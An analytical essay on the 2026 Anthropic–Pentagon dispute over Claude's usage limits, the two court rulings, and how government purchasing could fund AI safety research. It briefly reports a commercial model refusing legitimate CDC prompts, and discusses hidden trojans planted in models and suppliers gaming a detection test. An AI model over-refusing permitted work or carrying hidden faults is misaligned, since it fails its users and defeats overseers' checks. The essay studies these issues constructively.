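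Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave those that relied on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

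### What each side argued

The department argued mainly that elected leaders, who answer to voters, should decide what the armed forces do within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael gave an example from a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

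Michael also feared that Anthropic might interfere with its own software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that it made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

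Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be wrong. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

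The department has a strong argument that it has the authority to approve these uses of Claude, but that authority doesn't settle whether Claude was reliable enough for them.

Anthropic's two objections also have different implications for research. Better robustness could in principle remove the objection to autonomous weapons, so a military that wanted these weapons would have a reason to fund robustness research. Better robustness would not remove the main objection to mass surveillance, because it would only make the surveillance more effective.

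### How the two rulings fit together

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
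| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

The evidence before Judge Lin showed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The government stopped relying on the danger that Anthropic would interfere with a model already delivered, and argued instead that the company might hide changes in a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and ruled that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

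Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252 and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

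The D.C. Circuit was interpreting broader wording. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging or controlling something. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions for ever.

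Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for deliberate, deceptive attacks, not for a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

The rulings are mostly compatible because they apply different laws. The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the department's motive. Lin found that it had retaliated against criticism, while the appeals majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. They may have disagreed partly because they weighed different evidence, since Lin was also judging the wider bans and the angry public statements that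 announced them.

Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the department. Other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it in their other work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to it. That prediction is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

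### The contract as a share of revenue

Anthropic's award ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. In evidence to the district court, the company estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, its total revenue must have been at least that high, and the award could have supplied at most 5 per cent of it.

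| Developer's annual revenue | An award of $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 5% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.2% |

The true share was probably near the bottom of this range or below it. A company that could lose billions from customers connected to the government presumably earns much more from its other customers, and the department could spend less than the $200 million ceiling. For Google, $100 million is roughly 0.03 per cent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was about $350 billion in 2024.

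An award this small would have little effect on research through the market-size effect. Even if research responded as strongly as it did among Civil War limb makers, an extra 1 per cent of revenue would lead to only about 1 per cent more research, and safety's share of that research would barely change.

The award was only part of what the government bought. Intelligence and civilian agencies also used Claude, and in August 2025 GSA, the government's central buyer, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The government's share of Anthropic's revenue was therefore larger than the award alone accounted for, perhaps several times larger.

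A government can put far more of a developer's revenue at risk than it pays directly. Anthropic feared a loss of at least 20 times the award's yearly ceiling. Much of it would have come from other companies, because Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department.

That estimate calls for some caution because Anthropic was asking a court for protection and had a reason to stress the damage, although Lin noted that the government had not rebutted the figure. The figure also depended on the broadest bans taking effect, and Lin's ruling blocked them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals judges described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". By September Anthropic was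 saying that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Contractors, classified work and fear

Before any court had ruled, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the bans. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

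Contractors may avoid Claude even where the law allows it. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude only for civilian work has to keep it separate from its defence work and be able to prove that it has done so. Many may decide it is simpler to use one rival model for everything.

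Anthropic also lost its classified work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by 10 September the department had moved about 90 per cent of this work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month. The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. Michael, who was not a neutral judge, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

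A developer learns from customers like these how its model fails when the stakes are high, which can help both safety and capability research. Anthropic probably lost less of this knowledge than one might expect. It received feedback from the department but could not see what users typed, so it did not get reusable data as the Chinese police suppliers did.

The department replaced Claude in most of its classified systems in about six months, so Anthropic had limited leverage over it. Michael said depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. But parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April 2026, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity work.

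This suggests that such disputes could indirectly favour capability research. A developer that expects to clash with the government is in a better position if officials cannot easily replace its model. Capability research provides that protection more reliably than safety research does, unless the safety research also noticeably improves the product.

Fear of exclusion could influence companies that never have such a dispute. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the district court that the government's measures could discourage professional debate about how people might misuse AI. GSA's draft clause on refusals would put similar pressure on civilian suppliers.

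Hours after the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor's deal on the day Anthropic lost its own, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works. But the agreement suggests that a supplier can offer a technical safeguard, which takes at least some engineering, instead of a contractual limit.

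The threat did not make Anthropic give up its last two restrictions. The government told Lin that the company's valuation had since risen, and she answered that her order had been protecting the company from the bans. A smaller developer that relied on government customers would probably have found it much harder to refuse. Even Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining, before anyone threatened to exclude it.

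### What changed in the models

The dispute was about limits on how the department could use Claude. The department did not ask Anthropic for a more capable model or for less safety research, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened to exclude the company. Accepting his terms would have required no new research, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov.

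The models developers adapt for government are better evidence that state demand changes what developers make. The ordinary version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the system can't block anything.

An agency might want such a version because safeguards built for the general public may block legitimate questions. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

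Other developers have also adapted their products for government. xAI announced Grok for Government after its 2025 award, and by September 2026 officials were using models tuned for government on GenAI.mil. Developers sometimes loosen safeguards when they make these changes. But adapting a finished model may take only a small team, and none of these examples shows a developer moving researchers from safety to capability. Some of the work may even have helped safety, since a model that distinguishes a legitimate request from a dangerous one is safer than a model that refuses both.

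The case also revealed a need for interpretability. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models of its kind. The government's remaining fear, that a supplier might hide unwanted behaviour in a new version, therefore applies equally to OpenAI and xAI.

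The department and its cloud providers already test each new version of a model before approving it, but ordinary tests can miss the kind of planted fault that IARPA's TrojAI programme studied. If the department is worried about tampering by its suppliers, it has good reason to fund more of that research. In this dispute it instead demanded a contract term, then moved its work to other models that it understands no better.

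## Ways a buyer could raise demand for safety research

A buyer that fears hidden faults in a model, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, has options besides changing its contract or supplier. It can require a safety standard for everything it buys, favour safer products when comparing bids, publish test results, buy jointly with other governments, or promise to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet. Governments have used each of these methods in other fields, with mixed effects on research.

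### A standard for the state's own purchases

By 2008, 40 Californian cities had adopted green building rules, most of which required new municipal buildings to meet a standard called LEED. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied whether private developers also adopted the standard in cities whose rules covered only government property. They compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and taste for green products, measured by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses.

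For each year that a city's rule had been in force, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification, about 30 per cent of the average total of 7.4. The city registered 0.56 more government buildings, so there were nearly four additional private registrations for each additional government one. The number of local architects, builders and other professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by 22 per cent, though that estimate is only marginally significant. In neighbouring cities without a rule, private registrations rose by 12 per cent, which makes it less likely that the growth came simply from environmentally minded city governments giving green projects faster permits.

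Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for trained architects, and architects were waiting for clients before paying for training. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules merely made people aware of the standard. One weakness in the evidence is that when the researchers followed the same cities over time, the increase in cities with rules was no longer statistically significant, although the increase in neighbouring cities was.

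A similar deadlock could hold back AI safety. Few people will learn to test models against deliberate attacks if nobody pays for such tests, and buyers cannot easily ask for tests that few people can run. If a department required every model it buys to pass an outside test, testers would have some guaranteed work, and private customers could then hire them too.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their results to markets where governments buy little, where the investment brings few direct benefits or where the standard is already mature. Governments pay for about a quarter of US building maintenance and repair, a far larger share than they contribute to a frontier developer's revenue. Certified buildings also rent for 3 to 5 per cent more. Banks and hospitals might pay a similar premium for a model that resists attack, though probably not for interpretability research.

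A standard's effect also depends on what it rewards. Builders earn LEED certification by collecting points, which they can get for adding a bicycle rack or, at much greater cost, for cleaning up polluted land. The evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed, partly because the points reward design more than measured energy use. A pass mark can even lower quality, since suppliers that would have far exceeded it may stop just above it. If an AI standard gave points for documents as well as test results, suppliers would probably start with the documents.

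### Points for safety in a tender

A buyer can score competing bids on safety as well as price, instead of setting a pass mark. Germany made this kind of scoring easier in 2009, when it changed its procurement law so that officials could describe the result they wanted and reward new ways of achieving it. For example, a tender could require a supplier to light 18 streets to a given brightness with 85 per cent less energy than the existing lamps, rather than specify 280 street lights with 70-watt sodium lamps, as a traditional tender might. A buyer of an AI system could similarly set a limit on how often trained attackers can extract confidential records, and let the supplier decide how to meet it.

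*Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar, 2018) used survey data on 3,410 German firms to study the effects of public contracts. Firms whose public contracts included innovative work had a share of turnover from new products 8.7 percentage points higher than comparable firms. Firms with ordinary public contracts did no better than firms with none. But most of the gain came from products that were new only to the firm, and the effect on products new to the market was not statistically significant. Some of the extra turnover came from the government's own purchases, and the study could not determine how much came from private customers.

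Officials' caution may explain the lack of more original products. An official who buys something untried takes the blame if it fails, while the public enjoys most of the benefit if it works. Scoring bids for robustness would therefore probably spread existing defences to suppliers that lack them. This would make government systems safer but would not produce much new research.

Scoring can also become too elaborate. Krieger, Strecke and Prüfer (2026), in *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms' Innovation Performance Heterogeneity*, followed 4,675 German firms from 2012 to 2019. After winning tenders that officials decided on price alone, firms had 11.7 per cent lower turnover from new or improved products. For tenders with other criteria, the relationship was approximately

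change in ln(turnover from new products) = −0.124 + 0.037L − 0.003L²

where L is the average number of words in the list of criteria. Setting L to zero gives the result for price alone. The loss shrinks to about 1 per cent when the list has six words, then grows again. These rounded figures suggest that a short list of criteria cancels the harm of judging on price but does not make winning a public contract good for innovation.

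Krieger and colleagues measure how much a tender demands by counting words, which is crude, and they do not claim that the criteria caused the change. Still, their results give some support to the worry that paperwork may replace research. Long lists of criteria make bids more expensive and draw firms' attention to formal requirements. Another German study, *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026), also found that firms more exposed to procurement introduced slightly fewer products that were new to the market. A buyer can limit the problem by asking for one measured result, such as how well a system resists a team of attackers, instead of twenty documents.

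That result must carry enough weight in the scoring to affect what suppliers do. Suppose a tender gives 90 points for price and 10 for resistance to attack, and each 1 per cent off the price earns a point. A defence that earns four more points is worth the same as a 4 per cent price cut. Kim and Kesari put the median value of a US state AI contract at about $1 million. On a contract of that size, the defence would be worth about $40,000 to the supplier, and that amount pays for very little research.

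### Public tests of face recognition

Buyers can score safety only if somebody measures it, and face recognition has one of the longest records of public measurement. Developers send their software to NIST, the US standards agency, which runs it on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. A police force can use the results to set a minimum standard or to compare products, and a developer with a good result can advertise it.

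While these tests were running, the share of searches in which the best software failed to find the right person in a large photograph database fell from about 4 per cent in 2014 to about 0.2 per cent in 2018. NIST attributed the improvement largely to a new generation of neural networks, which developers would have had good reason to adopt even without the tests. The tests let buyers see the improvement, but it is unknown how much they contributed to it.

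The record on gaps in accuracy between demographic groups is less encouraging. In 2019 NIST reported that many programs that check whether two photographs show the same person falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. Some of the most accurate programs for searching databases had similar error rates across the groups, so large gaps were not inevitable. But NIST's later results still showed large differences for many products. A buyer that looked only at average accuracy would have given developers little reason to close the gaps.

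A smaller audit provides better evidence that publication itself can lead companies to improve. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported how often software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii misjudged people's sex from their faces. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the three companies' software again, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The comparison involves only five companies, and the three in the first audit may have improved mainly on the kind of photographs it used.

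Public tests can also cover deliberate attacks. In 2023 NIST published results for software designed to detect masks, printed photographs and other tricks for fooling a face matcher. This kind of test suits robustness because the tester knows which faces are fake, though testers have to keep changing the tricks. Interpretability is much harder to test this way because nobody has a reliable list of correct explanations to compare a tool's answers against.

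A test has more influence when a large buyer requires it. PATH's *Vaccine market-shaping 1980-2010* describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) began assessing vaccines in the 1980s and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought only those that met WHO standards. A manufacturer that failed the assessment therefore lost the business of many countries at once. The US government's 2024 purchasing memo, since replaced, moved toward such a requirement for face recognition.

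### Buying together

UNICEF's purchasing also shows how small buyers can act together as one large buyer. If a supplier makes a 10 per cent profit on each $1 million contract, a defence that costs $600,000 to develop uses up the profit from six contracts. The supplier will probably refuse if a single city insists on the defence, but if 60 governments insist together, developing it takes only a tenth of the profit from their contracts.

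Public agencies could negotiate common terms with their suppliers. This is the best reply to the objection that government is too small a customer to influence research, at least for companies that specialise in government work. Kim and Kesari point out that common terms are easier to negotiate because the same suppliers sell to many states. American local governments already have an organisation that could do this, the GovAI Coalition, which San José founded in 2023. It has more than 3,000 members from 900 public agencies. According to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, the coalition opened a shared library of contract templates and agreements in February 2025 that other agencies can use.

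Joint purchasing gives buyers less influence over frontier developers, which sell mostly to private customers. It also spreads weak contract terms as easily as strong ones. If all the members rely on the same supplier, one undiscovered weakness can affect them all. Kim and Kesari suggest shorter contracts, which governments would renew only after the supplier has retested its system.

### Guaranteed demand for vaccines

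The measures described so far apply to products already close to sale. To encourage something new, a government can enlarge the future market for it. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three American policies that did this for vaccines against six diseases. In 1986 the government protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, in 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began covering flu vaccination.

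Finkelstein compared research on these diseases with research on diseases that the policies did not affect. The number of new clinical trials, which test vaccines in people, rose 2.5-fold. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about 6 cents of extra yearly investment. She found no effect on patents or animal trials, although her data on both were less reliable. For most of the diseases, the new research brought no benefit to society because companies were mainly competing for one another's customers.

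Drug companies elsewhere have responded in different ways. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) found that Chinese firms did more research when they expected public insurance to cover their drugs. But when the US government extended health insurance to more low-income people under a 2010 law, clinical trials for their illnesses did not detectably increase.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it at a fixed price if it meets a set standard. It does more than enlarge the market, because fixing the price first avoids the later bargaining known as hold-up. In the model by Hart and his co-authors, this bargaining discourages investment.

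The best-known example concerned pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against it, and Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, began running the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who helped design the terms, describe them in *Advance Market Commitments*. Manufacturers could charge at most $3.50 a dose for ten years. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund equalled the share of that need it promised to supply. A promise of 30 million doses a year therefore earned 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, paid as a supplement on roughly the first fifth of the company's doses.

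The fund rewarded promised capacity because, under a simple subsidy per dose, a company with no competitors could build a small factory and still collect all the money, only more slowly.

### Did the promise produce new research?

Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in the eligible countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. Kremer and colleagues estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine at the slower pace, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened to it without the commitment.

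The effect on research has been more controversial. Development Today's *MSF on Gavi's revisionist history* records an exchange in which Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, credited the commitment with helping to bring about two vaccines against the strains common in poor countries. Manica Balasegaram of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) replied that this was untrue. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers had begun development before the commitment existed. By MSF's count, 82 per cent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK.

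Gavi's own evaluations support the critics on this point. *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016), Gavi's summary of an evaluation by the Boston Consulting Group, concludes that the commitment had "very little influence" on the speed of research because two suitable vaccines were already at an advanced stage. Gavi's final evaluation also found no evidence that the commitment accelerated new products. The commitment did lead manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which made the vaccine cheaper and easier to supply in large amounts.

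Kremer and colleagues always regarded this vaccine as a close target, for which the main problem was building enough capacity. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether a commitment would work for a product that still needs years of research. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds in a formal model that the best terms differ markedly with the product's stage of development. A safety commitment that copied the vaccine terms might mostly reward companies for tools they already have.

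### An advance commitment for a fault detector

A tool for finding trojans, the hidden faults that IARPA's TrojAI programme studied, is a reasonable candidate for such a promise. Governments want to know whether anyone has tampered with a model, and a tester can plant faults and see whether the tool finds them. A detector that examines the inside of the model might also advance interpretability. The terms below are invented.

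| Part of the commitment | Terms |
|---|---|
| Standard | Find at least 90% of planted faults, including unfamiliar kinds, and wrongly flag at most 1% of clean models |
| Test | A public laboratory runs the tool on secret models, some clean and some with faults |
| Price | $20,000 for each model checked, fixed for five years |
| Payout | A $100 million fund, which suppliers share in proportion to the checks they promise |

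The governments expect to need 1,000 checks a year. If 10 of the 1,000 models checked contain a trojan, a tool that meets the standard finds about 9. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 10 clean models, so roughly half its warnings are wrong. At 5 per cent, it would flag about 50 clean models, and officials would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Testing must cover many models to show that a tool's false alarm rate is low enough. If a tool raises no false alarms on *n* clean models, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. A limit of 1 per cent therefore requires about 300 clean models with no false alarms. The laboratory could not afford to train 300 frontier models, so it would have to use small ones or variations on a few larger ones. A tool might pass on those and still fail on the models that agencies buy.

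A supplier that promises 400 checks a year receives 40 per cent of the fund, or $40 million. The governments pay this as an extra $50,000 on each of its first 800 checks. Over five years the supplier carries out 2,000 checks and earns another $40 million at the fixed price. If each check costs $15,000 to run, $50 million remains to cover research and profit. Research that costs $20 million and has an even chance of success is then worth attempting, because the expected return is

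0.5 × $50 million − $20 million = $5 million

If the chance of success is only one in three, the supplier expects to lose about $3 million and does not attempt the research. To change that, the governments would have to enlarge the fund or pay for some of the research directly. If nobody meets the standard, the governments lose only what they spent on running the tests.

### How the commitment could fail

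A supplier might find a cheaper way to pass the test. Suppose it can spend $2 million on a detector that recognises the kinds of fault the laboratory has used before but misses most others. If *q* is the chance that this detector passes, the supplier expects to earn $(50*q* − 2) million. This is more than the $5 million it expects from honest research if *q* is above 14 per cent. To remove the incentive, the test would have to reject at least 86 per cent of such detectors, which would be difficult because the laboratory must guess what future attackers will do.

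The governments could make the cheap detector less attractive to suppliers by holding back half of the fund payment and testing the tool again after two years on new kinds of fault. A supplier that failed the second test would also lose the rest of its contract, so it would keep about $24 million instead of $50 million. The cheap detector would then be the better choice only if *q* was above 29 per cent. The second test works only if the laboratory has discovered better attacks by then.

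Companies may also try to influence the standard before the governments publish it. Kremer and colleagues expect firms with nearly finished products to lobby for specifications that suit their own approach and exclude their rivals. A company with a detector for image classifiers, for example, would have a strong reason to argue that the standard need not cover language models yet.

The vaccine scheme had another safeguard that would work badly for AI. Countries paid part of the price themselves, and Kremer and colleagues argue that such payments are a useful test of new products, since buyers will not pay for something that meets the specification but not their needs. An agency that pays $20,000 for a check can judge whether the tool is fast and easy to use but not whether a clean result is correct, so its willingness to pay is weak evidence that the detector works.

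Some goals cannot be turned into a standard, so a commitment can pay for tools that find planted faults but not yet for a general understanding of models. The laboratory knows the right answer about a trojan because it planted the trojan. Nobody knows the right answer about how an ordinary model reaches its conclusions, so if a buyer committed to buy "a true explanation of the model's reasoning", the supplier and the buyer would be left to argue over whether the tool had provided one. Fear of that argument would bring back the hold-up problem that the commitment was supposed to solve.

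### Proposals and trials since 2025

Most current proposals are less ambitious than an advance commitment. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks can reward safer AI if developers disclose risks in a standard form. They value an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the investment's value after allowing for risk, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return might vary and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose an agency expects a system to save it $10 million, with a σ of $4 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth $8 million to it. If an independent audit cuts σ to $2 million, the value rises to $9 million, and the agency should be willing to pay up to $1 million more for the audited system.

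This gives suppliers a commercial reason to reduce uncertainty, and government demand could help pay for the first audits. But as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, the formula includes only the buyer's gains and losses unless someone adds the harm to other people.

Several governments have adopted simpler versions. According to the OECD, Chile's central purchasing body has introduced standard tender documents for AI projects, with requirements for explainability, privacy and non-discrimination. In San José, a privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly and asks suppliers of high-risk systems to complete an AI FactSheet, after which the systems are tested and monitored. Kim and Kesari want states to adopt the same approach and agree on shared contract clauses, which they think a working group could write within a year. These measures mostly involve requests for information and tests,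 and none has yet been shown to affect research.

Britain has tried an advance commitment in AI, but for capability. In November 2025 the government announced that it would spend up to £100 million as the first customer for AI chips from British companies, paying once the chips met a set standard. Speed and energy use are much easier to specify than safety, so a government that favors advance commitments may use them for capability first. The same legal and financial arrangements could later support a safety tool if someone develops a good enough test for it.

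### Whether officials can choose well

Some economists think governments should not try to steer AI at all. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues that nobody can predict how a technology will develop. The inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it years after inventing it, and computer executives in the 1970s doubted that people would want a computer at home. An official who blocks an unpromising AI product might also block a later invention that depends on it.

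The essay is mainly about attempts to favour AI that creates jobs, which would require officials to predict how a product will affect productivity and employment across the whole economy. A buyer that asks for resistance to attack needs to know much less, because it only has to describe what it wants from its own system. Every buyer must do this anyway, and leaving safety out of the description is also a choice. But officials face the same problem of limited knowledge when they decide which attacks to test. A requirement that names one defence could lock suppliers into it, so a buyer should specify the result and update the test often.

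The Economic Innovation Group also warns that large AI companies know more than the officials who regulate them and could shape the rules to keep out newcomers. Expensive tests could easily keep them out. Kim and Kesari expect clear, standard clauses to help small companies, which cannot afford staff to deal with each government separately. Both could be right, depending on who pays for the tests. If a public laboratory runs them for free, as NIST does for face recognition, taking part costs a small company much less.

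Strict terms may also drive good suppliers away. For the pneumococcal vaccine, Kremer and colleagues calculated that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that manufacturers would refuse, because a refusal would have led to many deaths while overpaying would only have wasted money. The same reasoning suggests paying generously for safety instead of demanding it at the usual price. Awarding points for safety in a tender is less likely to drive suppliers away than setting a minimum standard, because a supplier that does badly on safety can still win with a much better product. For systems that could seriously hurt people, though, the buyer may want a minimum standard because it excludes unsafe suppliers.

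### Where direct grants work better

Government demand has an advantage over grants because it involves far more money. Czarnitzki and colleagues note that German public procurement was worth about €250 billion a year, around a hundred times what the government gave companies in research subsidies. They cite an estimate that about a tenth of it could stimulate innovation. Redirecting even a little of this spending could outweigh a generous grant programme.

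But a buyer can reward only what it can recognise in a finished product. A grant pays for work before there is any result, so the funder has to judge the researchers and their plan. This is difficult too, but experts can often tell whether a study of a model's internal workings is worth doing long before anyone could specify its outcome. State programmes such as the UK's Alignment Project already fund such research.

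| Safety work | Can a buyer measure the result? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting known attacks | Yes, if the test questions stay secret | Minimum standard or points in a tender |
| Finding planted faults | Yes, because the tester knows the answer | Advance commitment |
| Resisting new kinds of attack | Partly, by testing again as attacks improve | Repeated public tests, with payment spread over time |
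| Explaining how a model works internally | Not yet | Grants |

Studies of other fields fit this division. Larger vaccine markets led to more clinical trials but had no detectable effect on earlier-stage research. In the German data, research grants were associated with higher sales of products new to the market, while public contracts were not. However, more inventive firms may simply have been better at winning grants. Gavi's 2016 evaluation concluded that early-stage products probably need several kinds of support.

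Supporters of advance commitments mostly agree. Donald Light, a professor who served on the working group that developed the idea, criticised it. The Center for Global Development replied that nobody had proposed cutting direct funding for research. The Center expected vaccines to arrive fastest if donors both paid for research and promised to buy the resulting vaccines.

Grants could also fund the development of measurements that AI safety lacks. If researchers found a reliable way to check whether an explanation matches what a model did, agencies could include that check in tenders, and companies would have a reason to compete on it. Until then, a government that relied only on purchasing would probably get better defences against familiar attacks and very little interpretability research.
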